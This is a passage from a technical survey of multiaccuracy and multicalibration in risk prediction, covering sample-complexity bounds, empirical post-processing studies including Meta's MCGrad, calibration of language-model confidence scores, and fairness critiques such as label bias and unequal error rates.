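Random predictions treat identical applicants differently. They also make a model harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce, as Noarov and Roth (2026) point out in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Before that paper, every algorithm known to reach the 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration made random predictions, and the best bound for fixed predictions was about 1/ε⁶.

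Noarov and Roth give an example in which tossing the coins once and keeping the results ruins calibration. Half of all applicants are of a type that always defaults, and the other half are of a type that always repays. The predictor gives each defaulter a 1/3 chance of repayment with probability 2/3, and a 2/3 chance otherwise. It does the reverse for repayers. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, since a third of the people with a prediction of 1/3 repay, as do two thirds of those with a prediction of 2/3. But if everyone of a given type must get the same one of these two predictions, the ECE is at least 1/6.

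Keeping the results works when every type is rare, because the errors from many separate tosses mostly cancel. Very common types are also easy, since the lender can estimate their outcome rates directly. The hard types are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second. For ε = 0.05 and about 8,000 cases, these are roughly the types that each make up between 0.01 and 5 percent of the population.

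Noarov and Roth solve this by computing a confidence interval for each type's true probability and allowing only predictions near that interval. The more common a type is, the narrower its interval, and the less its prediction can vary before the algorithm fixes it. The resulting predictor has fixed outputs and reaches the same rate as the random ones. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

For calibrated multiaccuracy, however, fixed predictions require more data than random ones unless log|C| is close to 1/ε or larger. Multiaccuracy constrains only the average prediction for each type, so a random predictor can get these averages right while many types share a few prediction values. When each type has a single fixed prediction, multiaccuracy on a suitable class forces most types to have their own values, so calibration has to hold for each of these types separately.

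All three lower bounds require about 1/ε² cases for each type that a predictor has to distinguish. At ε = 0.05, the number of types is about 4.5 for calibrated multiaccuracy with random predictions, 7.4 for calibrated multiaccuracy with fixed predictions, and 20 for multicalibration.

Lu and colleagues' method for fixed predictions may take exponential time, although their method for random predictions is efficient. A lender that needs both speed and fixed predictions can use Noarov and Roth's algorithm and include the whole population in C. This also guarantees calibrated multiaccuracy, but it needs 8,000 cases, as multicalibration does, instead of 2,900.

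### Computation

The amount of data needed grows only with log|C|, so a very large class C adds little to it, but it can make the search for violations impractically slow. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a general algorithm for multicalibration whose running time grows in proportion to |C|. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that any algorithm that works for every class needs at least |C|^t steps for some constant t > 0. Multiaccuracy has a similar problem, because both requirements are closely tied to agnostic learning.

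A class with more structure may allow a faster search. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (October 2026) assumes that the algorithm can call a procedure for empirical risk minimization (ERM), which finds the function in a class that best fits the data. In this paper, the procedure receives cases with positive or negative weights and returns the function in C with the largest weighted sum.

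With this procedure, an algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor from about d/ε³ cases. Here d is the VC dimension of C, the size of the largest set of cases that functions in C can divide in every possible way. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ cases. An algorithm that can go through the whole class, or a finite approximation of it, needs only 1/ε³ + d/ε². For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 160,000 cases with the ERM procedure and 16,000 without it.

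The paper proves that this increase is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε and the algorithm can access C only through a polynomial number of ERM calls. The proof does not rule out faster methods for a specific class with known structure. In theory, the number of calls is about d/ε⁶, or 1.3 billion in this example.

Measuring an existing predictor's multicalibration error can be harder than learning a new predictor. The ordinary error uses one subgroup for all predictions, but the direction of the error can differ between predictions, so the known method tries every combination of directions. This takes about a million ERM calls for a predictor with 20 distinct values. The swap error takes only 40 calls because an auditor can search each level set separately. For some classes, even approximating the ordinary error closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists under standard assumptions.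 An auditor can still use the swap error as an upper bound on the ordinary error.

### When cases arrive one at a time

In online forecasting, the forecaster predicts each case before seeing its outcome, and an adversary may choose the outcomes. Multiaccuracy is no harder in this setting. Lu and colleagues use an online method whose average error after T rounds is about √(log|C|/T). If we leave out log|C|, reaching ε = 0.05 again takes about 400 rounds.

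*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that the total multicalibration error over T rounds must grow at a rate of about T^{2/3}, which existing algorithms match. The average error is then about T^{−1/3}, so reaching an average error of 0.05 takes about 8,000 rounds, as with a fixed population.

The proof uses a sequence in which the forecaster can see the true probability in every round. Suppose there are 8,000 rounds and 20 true probabilities, each of which comes up 400 times. If the forecaster always reports the truth, chance alone produces a total error of around √400 = 20 for each value, or 400 in all, which averages 0.05 per round.

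If calibration were the only requirement, the forecaster could sometimes do better by reporting false probabilities whose errors cancel. The proof of the lower bound rules this out by using three groups of rounds, in which the forecast is well above, well below, or close to the true probability. Errors from false forecasts then cannot cancel, while true forecasts still have errors due to chance. When group membership cannot depend on the forecast, the proof uses a number of groups that grows as log³T.

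The exact rate for online calibration without subgroups is still unknown. The January paper gives a known lower bound of T^{0.54389} for the total error over T rounds. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) cites an upper bound of T^{0.663} by Dai and Fishelson. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an average error of 0.05 takes somewhere between 700 and 7,300 rounds.

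### More than two possible outcomes

With k outcome classes, a prediction is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1, so k − 1 of them can vary freely. The lower-bound argument can use a grid of types with about 1/ε values in each of k − 1 directions. Each type still needs about 1/ε² cases, so the rate for multicalibration becomes 1/ε^{k+1}. At ε = 0.05, this rate gives 8,000 cases for two classes, 160,000 for three, 3.2 million for four and about 200 trillion for ten.

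The same growth occurs when a model predicts several properties of a single numerical outcome. In an example from *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a hospital needs about 1/ε⁵ cases to predict the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. The hospital cannot avoid this by predicting the variance alone. If half of its patients always stay one day and the other half two, the variance is 0 in each half but 1/4 overall, so no prediction of variance can be calibrated on both halves and on the whole population. Predicting the mean as well separates the two halves.

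Gopalan and colleagues note that the amount of data multiaccuracy needs stays near 1/ε² however many classes there are. The amount needed for their low-degree versions of multicalibration grows only polynomially with the number of classes.

Without subgroups, online calibration can also avoid exponential growth in k. Methods that place a grid over all possible predictions need about (1/ε)^{O(k)} rounds. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) showed that for any fixed ε, a number of rounds polynomial in k is enough, and Fishelson and Mohri reduced the number to k^{O(1/ε)}. But for ε = 0.05 the exponent is a constant times 20, so this improves on the grid methods only when there are many classes. The 2025 paper also proves that the number of rounds must grow faster than any polynomial in k if ε shrinks in proportion to a power of 1/k.

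Online multicalibration can take far fewer rounds when the true probabilities follow a simple pattern. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about k/ε^{s+2} rounds for k classes and an error of ε if the true probabilities vary in only s directions. The algorithm does not need to know s or the directions in advance. If there are ten classes and every case's true probabilities mix the same two distributions in varying proportions, then s is 1, and an error of 0.05 takes about 80,000 rounds instead of 200 trillion. If the true probabilities never change, s is 0 and 4,000 rounds are enough. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

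## Does calibrating per subgroup improve real models?

Multicalibration sometimes improves real models. It has helped most with simple or poorly calibrated models and with image and text classifiers. Well-trained networks on tabular data have often needed little correction. Few experiments have compared multicalibration with multiaccuracy on the same data.

### A comparison across nine datasets

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary training with two kinds of post-processing. The first recalibrates predictions over the whole population, with methods including isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function from predictions to outcome rates, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. The second is multicalibration, using the cell-by-cell algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and the game-based algorithms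 of Haghtalab and colleagues.

Five of the datasets were tabular. They covered the incomes of 195,665 Californians, 114,185 mortgage applications in Texas, 45,211 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, and the medical visits of 11,079 US households. Hansen and colleagues trained six types of model on each. The other four datasets contained images or text, and the largest networks had about 90 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards. Each dataset had roughly 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as Black women or reviews containing the word "book", and every subgroup made up at least 0.5 percent of the data.

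They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data, varying the settings and the share of training data held out for post-processing. For each model and algorithm, they kept the run with the lowest worst-subgroup error on validation data. The table shows the test results for small neural networks. Each entry gives the worst subgroup's calibration error, measured by a smoothed version of the ECE without weighting by subgroup size, with accuracy in brackets.

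| Data | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Cell-by-cell algorithm | Game-based algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.058 (81.2%) | 0.057 (81.1%) | 0.063 (61.5%) | 0.055 (81.0%) |
| Mortgages | 0.092 (82.4%) | 0.071 (83.1%) | 0.076 (75.4%) | 0.065 (82.9%) |
| Bank marketing | 0.046 (90.1%) | 0.040 (90.0%) | 0.039 (87.9%) | 0.039 (90.0%) |
| Credit default | 0.061 (81.9%) | 0.059 (78.1%) | 0.049 (78.1%) | 0.073 (78.1%) |
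| Medical visits | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration does not improve on ordinary training for these networks, although the mortgage data look like an exception. On the other datasets, no improvement exceeded 0.012. Some of the remaining error may be noise, since the smallest income subgroup has only about 260 test cases.

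Isotonic regression often did about as well as multicalibration, and it has no settings to tune. Platt scaling was riskier. It raised the network's worst-subgroup error on the mortgage data from 0.092 to 0.149. When Guy and colleagues tested a model that predicted whether households had a laptop, Platt scaling raised their noise-adjusted measure from 0.05 to 0.41, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.03.

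### Results that do not depend on the model

The low accuracies in the cell-by-cell column almost certainly come from runs in which Hansen and colleagues held out all the training data. With no data left to train a model, the algorithm started from a prediction of 1/2 for everyone. This would explain why different model types often have nearly identical results. On the income data, five of the six model types have a worst-subgroup error of about 0.063 and an accuracy of about 61.5 percent. Results repeat in this way in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and tabular dataset.

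A predictor built this way uses only people's subgroup memberships. It can be well calibrated within every subgroup and still carry very little information (Section 5). Choosing runs by worst-subgroup error alone can therefore select a nearly useless predictor, and these 25 results are weak evidence of what the algorithm does to a trained model.

The other five results all come from the two largest tabular datasets.

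| Model and data | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Cell-by-cell algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.063 (77.9%) | 0.066 (77.5%) | 0.037 (78.3%) |
| Logistic regression, mortgages | 0.101 (82.7%) | 0.087 (83.2%) | 0.040 (83.0%) |
| Naive Bayes, mortgages | 0.165 (80.8%) | 0.116 (81.7%) | 0.059 (81.7%) |
| Random forest, mortgages | 0.088 (86.8%) | 0.048 (86.9%) | 0.047 (86.2%) |
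| Decision tree, mortgages | 0.055 (86.3%) | 0.057 (86.0%) | 0.051 (85.8%) |

Multicalibration helped logistic regression and naive Bayes (a simple model that treats features as independent within each outcome class) much more than isotonic regression did, without reducing accuracy. For the random forest, isotonic regression worked just as well.

The choice of subgroups also mattered. Hansen and colleagues repeated the mortgage experiment with subgroups based on the type of loan, the supervising agency, local income and whether there was a co-applicant. The cell-by-cell algorithm then cut the worst-subgroup error of logistic regression from 0.168 to 0.026 and raised its accuracy from 82.7 to 86.2 percent. Most other conclusions stayed the same.

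### Images and text

Multicalibration made a clearer difference to larger networks. Hansen and colleagues tested six combinations of network and dataset, using the same measures as before.

| Network and task | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Cell-by-cell algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tumours in tissue images | 0.076 (96.5%) | 0.031 (97.7%) | 0.018 (97.8%) |
| DenseNet-121, tumours in tissue images | 0.047 (97.4%) | 0.047 (97.2%) | 0.018 (97.0%) |
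| Vision transformer, hair colour in photos | 0.068 (92.0%) | 0.057 (92.2%) | 0.031 (92.6%) |
| ResNet-50, hair colour in photos | 0.028 (94.5%) | 0.051 (93.3%) | 0.024 (93.4%) |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 (91.5%) | 0.032 (91.6%) | 0.043 (91.5%) |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 (86.7%) | 0.078 (86.3%) | 0.047 (84.8%) |

The cell-by-cell algorithm at least halved the worst-subgroup error in four of the six cases. For toxic comments, isotonic regression did better. The game-based algorithms never clearly beat the cell-by-cell one here, though Hansen and colleagues suggest that the game-based algorithms may have needed a wider search for good settings.

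### The cost of holding back data

Data held out for post-processing cannot also be used to train the model. For the neural network on the mortgage data, holding out 40 percent gave the lowest worst-subgroup error, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower than with 10 percent held out, which gave the highest accuracy. These trade-offs were most visible when 40 to 80 percent of the data was held out.

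The ResNet-50 results suggest that the smaller training set itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 94.5 percent to between 93.3 and 93.5 percent under every form of post-processing, including Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters.

Reusing the training data avoids the need to hold data out, but it risks leaving little to correct, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few errors there. For most models on the mortgage data, reuse worked about as well as holding data out. On the credit card data, reuse raised the worst-subgroup error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

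### Why ordinary training can come close

A model that is close to the true probabilities p* must be nearly multicalibrated. Its multicalibration error, weighted by subgroup size, is at most the square root of its average squared distance to p*. If the average squared distance is 0.0025, the weighted error is at most 0.05 for every subgroup. But this explanation applies only to models that are already very accurate.

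*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an argument that also covers networks far from p*. Suppose a network p with n nodes has a multicalibration error of γ on some test c, and a network with k nodes can compute c from the features and the prediction. Adding the right multiple of c to p lowers the average squared error by at least γ², as in the boosting proofs. The corrected predictor is itself a network with about n + k nodes, so a large γ means that a slightly larger network could have noticeably lower squared error.

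If p already has the lowest squared error possible for its size, this can happen only at sizes where about k extra nodes would reduce the best achievable error by at least γ². There cannot be many such sizes, because the squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. Błasiok and colleagues show there are at most (k + 2)/γ². At every other size, the best network is multicalibrated with tolerance γ.

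The earlier example with jobs, savings and guarantors shows how a predictor of an unlucky size can fail. Applicants repay if they have at least two of the three, and the best predictor limited to one feature might use jobs. It predicts 3/4 for applicants with a job and 1/4 for the rest. Among applicants with savings, its average prediction is 1/2, but three quarters of them repay, so the predictor is not even multiaccurate. A predictor limited to two features makes the same error for applicants with the third, and using all three features removes the error.

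The bound on the number of unlucky sizes is about a million for tests computed by networks of 100 nodes and a tolerance of 0.01. It rises to about 100 million with the tolerance of 0.001 needed to protect a subgroup of 2 percent, as in earlier examples. Adding a small penalty for each node avoids the unlucky sizes, but the network may still need to be very large.

The theorem also concerns the lowest possible error over the whole population. It does not show that standard training methods find a network that achieves this error, or how much data they would need. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". The theorem covers only subgroups that a network can identify from its inputs. In the tissue images, for example, the subgroups were hospitals and slides, which the classifier did not receive as separate inputs.

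Hansen and colleagues' results fit the theorem only loosely. Their small tabular networks were already close to multicalibrated, while their much larger image and text networks had more to gain from post-processing. The researchers suggest that the larger networks may not have learned to represent the relevant subgroups.

### MCGrad at Meta

The largest reported deployment of multicalibration is at Meta. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that requires a list of features instead of a list of subgroups. It works as follows:

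1. Fit a set of boosted decision trees to the outcomes, using each case's features and its current prediction as inputs. Add the trees' output to the log-odds of the current prediction.
2. Multiply the new log-odds by a constant, usually slightly above 1, that minimizes the loss.
3. Repeat with the new predictions until the loss on validation data stops falling.

A branch of one of these trees might contain users over 60 with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3. Minimizing the loss makes the average residual in each such branch close to zero. At first this holds only for ranges of the old predictions, but once the predictions stop changing, the average residual is also close to zero within ranges of the final predictions, which is multicalibration. If the trees used only the features, the same argument would give multiaccuracy.

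The repetition matters in practice. With only one round, the worst-subgroup error more than doubled on six of 11 public datasets. Some datasets needed more than 20 rounds.

MCGrad also guards against overfitting at extreme predictions by requiring each branch to contain enough uncertainty, measured as the sum of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over its cases. The default minimum is 20, which takes 80 cases with a prediction of 0.5 but about 2,020 with a prediction of 0.01. If the first round makes the validation loss worse, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

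In the public tests, Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression and compared MCGrad with three other methods. One, from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), fits a single set of shallow trees. That paper also tested on image and text data because Hansen and colleagues had found so little effect on tabular data. The table shows the average reduction in the noise-adjusted error of the worst subgroup.

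| Method | Subgroups generated from all features | Subgroups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Single set of shallow trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Cell-by-cell algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The first column favours MCGrad because the shallow trees and the cell-by-cell algorithm corrected only the subgroups chosen in advance. On those subgroups, the shallow trees did almost as well as MCGrad.

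MCGrad reduced the average log loss by 10.4 percent, and Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. But boosted trees can improve a lot on logistic regression, which was also one of the models that benefited most in the 2024 study. Seven of Tax and colleagues' 11 datasets were at least as large as the largest tabular dataset in that study.

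MCGrad has a clearer advantage in speed. With 1,000 subgroups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the shallow trees and 5,019 for the cell-by-cell algorithm.

### What changed in production

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On one platform, Tax and colleagues ran live experiments with 27 models that already used Platt scaling. Replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad significantly improved results for 24 of them, and Meta adopted the new versions. For the four models with exact figures, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose by between 1.4 and 33.4 percent.

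On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

| Measure | 120 models, first period | 65 models, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in ECE | −53.8% | −58.2% |
| Change in ECE at the 90th percentile | +7.6% | +26.2% |

Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations.

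These production results cover overall accuracy and calibration, so they do not show how much calibration improved within subgroups. They also do not show whether retraining the original models on the same data would have helped as much. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so the better rankings must come from information the new trees extracted from the features.

### Clinical risk scores

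Health researchers often check calibration by subgroup without correcting each subgroup separately. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* tested a score for the risk of falls on 32,410 people aged 18 to 65 in mental health and learning disability services. To avoid overfitting, the researchers adjusted the score with the same intercept and slope for every subgroup. A shared adjustment cannot fix a score that is too high for one group and too low for another when both groups receive the same predictions.

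*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes an audit by race, gender, hospital and insurance type. One test fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. In a subgroup that passes, the residuals average to zero, and so do their products with the log-odds. This condition is very similar to degree 2 of low-degree multicalibration, so it is stricter than multiaccuracy but can miss errors in the middle of the range. The audit also uses smoothed calibration curves, which can reveal those errors.

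Barda et al. and La Cava et al. applied multicalibration to health data before 2024, but Hansen et al. note that these studies used small models or only one or two datasets.

### Confidence scores for language models

A language model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to 100 answers about state capitals and to 100 academic citations. If 90 of the capitals and 50 of the citations are correct, the model is calibrated overall but underconfident about capitals and overconfident about citations. A multiaccuracy check on the two topics would detect this error. Multicalibration is needed only when errors at different confidence levels within a topic cancel out.

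Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Pennsylvania use similar examples to motivate *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). Prompts have no column for race or age, so the researchers create subgroups by clustering prompts with similar numerical representations and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

Detommaso and colleagues also change the cell-by-cell algorithm to reduce overfitting. Their version can correct all cases in a subgroup with predictions up to v, or all those with predictions of at least v, instead of only the cases in one bin. If a subgroup has 200 cases spread evenly over ten bins, a correction to the lower half of the range uses 100 cases, compared with 20 for a single bin. They report substantial improvements in calibration and accuracy over existing methods across several question-answering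 datasets and language models.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to the scores of a verifier, a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct. The subgroups can depend on the response as well as the prompt.

Prompts can also be grouped by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, a model trained mainly on English, was well calibrated only in English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language tested. The paper's remedy takes confidence scores from the network's intermediate layers and can choose different layers for each language, but it does not use multicalibration.

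### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration on the same data

Neither Hansen and colleagues nor Tax and colleagues included a method for multiaccuracy alone. The face experiments with Multiaccuracy Boost measured classification errors, so they cannot provide the missing results.

In 2022, Gopalan and colleagues compared multiaccuracy, degree-2 multicalibration and full multicalibration in one small numerical experiment. They started with an overconfident predictor and used boosting to achieve each of the three. Multiaccuracy did not correct the overconfidence. Degree-2 multicalibration reduced it without making the subgroup averages worse. Full multicalibration also reduced it but overfitted much more, so with a fixed amount of data the strictest requirement may give worse results on new cases.

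Bharti and colleagues applied correction methods for multiaccuracy and multicalibration to a logistic regression, a random forest and a decision tree, using the same Californian census data. Their main results cover only multicalibration, because it implies multiaccuracy, so those results do not show how much multicalibration adds beyond multiaccuracy.

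## What unfair treatment can both requirements miss?

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare predictions with recorded outcomes in a chosen class of subgroups. Neither can detect unfairness already in the records or protect groups outside the class. Critics also object that both allow unequal error rates and do not account for why outcomes differ. On most of these points, multicalibration is no better than multiaccuracy.

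### Outcomes that record the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a tool that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care they would need. In the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, its scores were well calibrated for costs. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they had worse access to it.

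An audit by race that used costs as the outcome would have found little wrong, even if it had checked each score separately. Multicalibration requires more tests than multiaccuracy, but all of them would have used the same costs.

Risk scores in criminal justice have a similar problem. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that a score calibrated for rearrest need not be calibrated for reoffending. Suppose 40 percent of people released in each of two equally large districts reoffend, but police rearrest three quarters of reoffenders in one district and half in the other. The recorded rearrest rates are then 30 and 20 percent. If C contains the districts, multiaccuracy alone requires average predictions of 0.3 and 0.2, although the true risk is 0.4 in both.

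Leaving out a feature can help in such cases, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which doing so improves predictions of the true outcome. A model that doesn't know the district would predict 0.25 for everyone. That is still too low, but the average squared distance from the true rate of 0.4 falls from 0.025 to 0.0225, and the model no longer rates one district as riskier than the other. A richer class C can therefore make predictions worse when the labels are biased.

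Missing features cause a different problem. If a lender knows only that applicants belong to a disadvantaged community, p* is the same for all of them, and predicting the community's average repayment rate for everyone satisfies both requirements. The lender may also not know which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose two groups have identical recorded features but repay at rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Haghtalab and colleagues note that a fully multicalibrated predictor may not exist in such cases. Here even multiaccuracy is impossible, because both groups must receive the same average prediction, and a lender without the membership data would never notice the error.

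Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias in the training data from bias that an algorithm adds while learning, and they offer multicalibration as protection only against the second.

Sometimes the remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 percent under the second. This remedy requires a record of the better outcome. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to recover true outcomes from biased records, but it needs other measurements that the source of the bias does not affect.

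### Unequal error rates

In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, was more likely to overestimate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a predictor can rarely be calibrated for both groups and also avoid such a difference in errors.

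They define balance for the positive class as having the same average prediction for positive cases in every group. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for negative cases. Together these generalize equal false negative and false positive rates. Let a group have an outcome rate b, an average prediction a₁ for its positive cases and an average prediction a₀ for its negative cases. If the group's overall average prediction is right, then

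(1 − b)a₀ + b·a₁ = b, or equivalently a₀/(1 − a₁) = b/(1 − b).

Suppose outcome rates are 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in another, and positive cases have an average score of 0.7 in both. Negative cases must then average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. When outcome rates differ, both balance conditions can hold only if negative cases average a₀ = 0 and positive cases average a₁ = 1, which means perfect prediction. The theorem assumes calibration within each group, but this argument only requires each group's average score to equal its outcome rate, so multiaccuracy conflicts with balance in the same way.

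Multicalibration can even increase the imbalance. In the earlier four-cell example, both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, and the average prediction for positive cases is 0.56 in group A and 0.8 in group B. After multicalibration, these averages become 0.52 and 1. The new predictions are more accurate, but the difference between the groups doubles because the features are much less informative about group A.

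Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to argue that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination. An algorithm predicts, a year in advance, the chance of rain on ten winter days in two cities. It gives 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's, yet they had a forecast of 0.8 while B's had 0.2. If a forecast above 1/2 counts as predicting rain, the false positive rate is 100 percent in A and zero in B, even though the algorithm was wrong on two days in each city.

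They reply that nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be dry, but anyone could see that A's climate was rainier. Even the true probabilities p* violate balance here. Forecasting 0.5 everywhere would restore balance, but the average forecast would then be wrong by 0.3 in both cities.

Two later papers also defend calibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects balance as a criterion for risk scores and shows that calibrated scores can still rank positive cases above negative ones equally well in each group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) considers people who use scores to make decisions about themselves. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, women can use them more successfully than men can, which may itself be unfair.

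### Deliberate correction

Lending, unlike the rain example, may involve past injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that members of a community may have low salaries because of historical discrimination, so a lender might depart from p* on purpose. They cite Hardt and colleagues, who promote equalized odds (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups) as a form of "corrective discrimination". But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would not use equalized odds to predict Tay-Sachs disease, because it could lower the predicted risk for people who are at higher risk.

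A lender could also keep its multicalibrated predictions and equalize error rates when it makes decisions, for example by using a different approval threshold for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the predictions do not change.

In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023) ask when an algorithm can learn to predict outcomes in a fairer world from real outcomes alone. Suppose group A repays at a rate of 0.7 and group B at 0.4, and the rates would be equal in the fairer world. Replacing each true probability p* in B with 0.5 + 0.5p* raises B's average to 0.7. An algorithm can learn to predict these new probabilities because B's new average depends only on its old one.

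Other corrections cannot be learned. Suppose the fairer world adds 0.2 to each probability in B, up to a maximum of 1. If everyone in B has a true probability of 1/2, the new average is 0.7. If half are certain to repay and half are certain to default, it is 0.6. Data in which each set of features appears only once cannot distinguish these cases, so no algorithm can determine which average is right. The paper proves that this problem determines which corrections can be learned, and that the same corrections can be learned for multiaccuracy and multicalibration. A correction that equalizes average predictions for positive cases can fail for the same reason.

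### Who chooses the subgroups?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for members of different groups, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 70 percent of women with a score of 0.7 repay, but only 50 percent of self-employed women with that score do. Calibration among women does not determine what the score means for a self-employed woman, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hu argues that the claim would require calibration in every group a person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor could achieve.

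Multicalibration covers many more groups than the calibration Hu criticizes, but someone still has to choose them, and neither multicalibration nor multiaccuracy guarantees anything for groups outside the chosen class C. If C contains all combinations of four attributes, both may miss an error that affects only people with a particular combination of five. For groups in C, multicalibration is the stronger requirement, because multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee what a particular score means in any group.

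Small groups are also hard to protect. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that act as judges, and its guarantee against bias towards a named group weakens as the group shrinks. Multiaccuracy checks only the group's overall average, so it can protect some groups that are too small to check at each score. Bharti and colleagues note that no method can guarantee either requirement when group membership is unknown, although proxies for membership can bound the error.

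Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address the problem of choosing groups by making C as rich as possible, which requires no list of protected attributes. But even the richest class they consider excludes groups that can be identified only from the outcomes, such as the dry days in city A.

*Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of groups with a measure of similarity between people. The method estimates the error in each person's prediction from the observed errors for similar people, then corrects the prediction. It can find a cluster of underestimated people even if no one has identified what they have in common. But someone still has to choose the measure of similarity, and this determines which clusters the method can find.

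### Arbitrary treatment of individuals

Many predictors can satisfy the same requirement, and the choice among them may be arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) describes how a person can receive conflicting classifications from models that perform almost equally well overall.

Fairness corrections can make this worse. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to predict student performance, changing only the random seed. The models mostly agreed before a fairness correction, but afterwards the predictions for 20 percent of students were comparable to a coin toss. The correction targeted equalized odds, so this is only indirect evidence about multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

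The choice of model can also affect some groups more than others. In one toxicity classification task in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), it could change the label of about 68 percent of comments that mentioned Muslims.

Multicalibration excludes some arbitrary predictors that pass multiaccuracy, such as those that assign 0 or 1 at random, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose half of applicants have a job and, independently, half have savings. The probability of repayment is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with one and 0.9 with both. One model uses only job status and predicts 0.7 for people with a job and 0.3 for the rest. Another does the same with savings. If C contains only the whole population, both models are perfectly multicalibrated, yet for the half of applicants who have exactly one of the two, one model predicts 0.7 and the other 0.3.

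Long, Hsu and colleagues recommend averaging the models. In this example, averaging gives everyone with exactly one of the two the correct prediction of 0.5. The average is still multiaccurate but no longer calibrated, because people with both get a prediction of 0.7 but repay at a rate of 0.9.

A lender can also add the difference between two models, p₁(x) − p₂(x), to C as a test function. If both models pass this test with zero error, then

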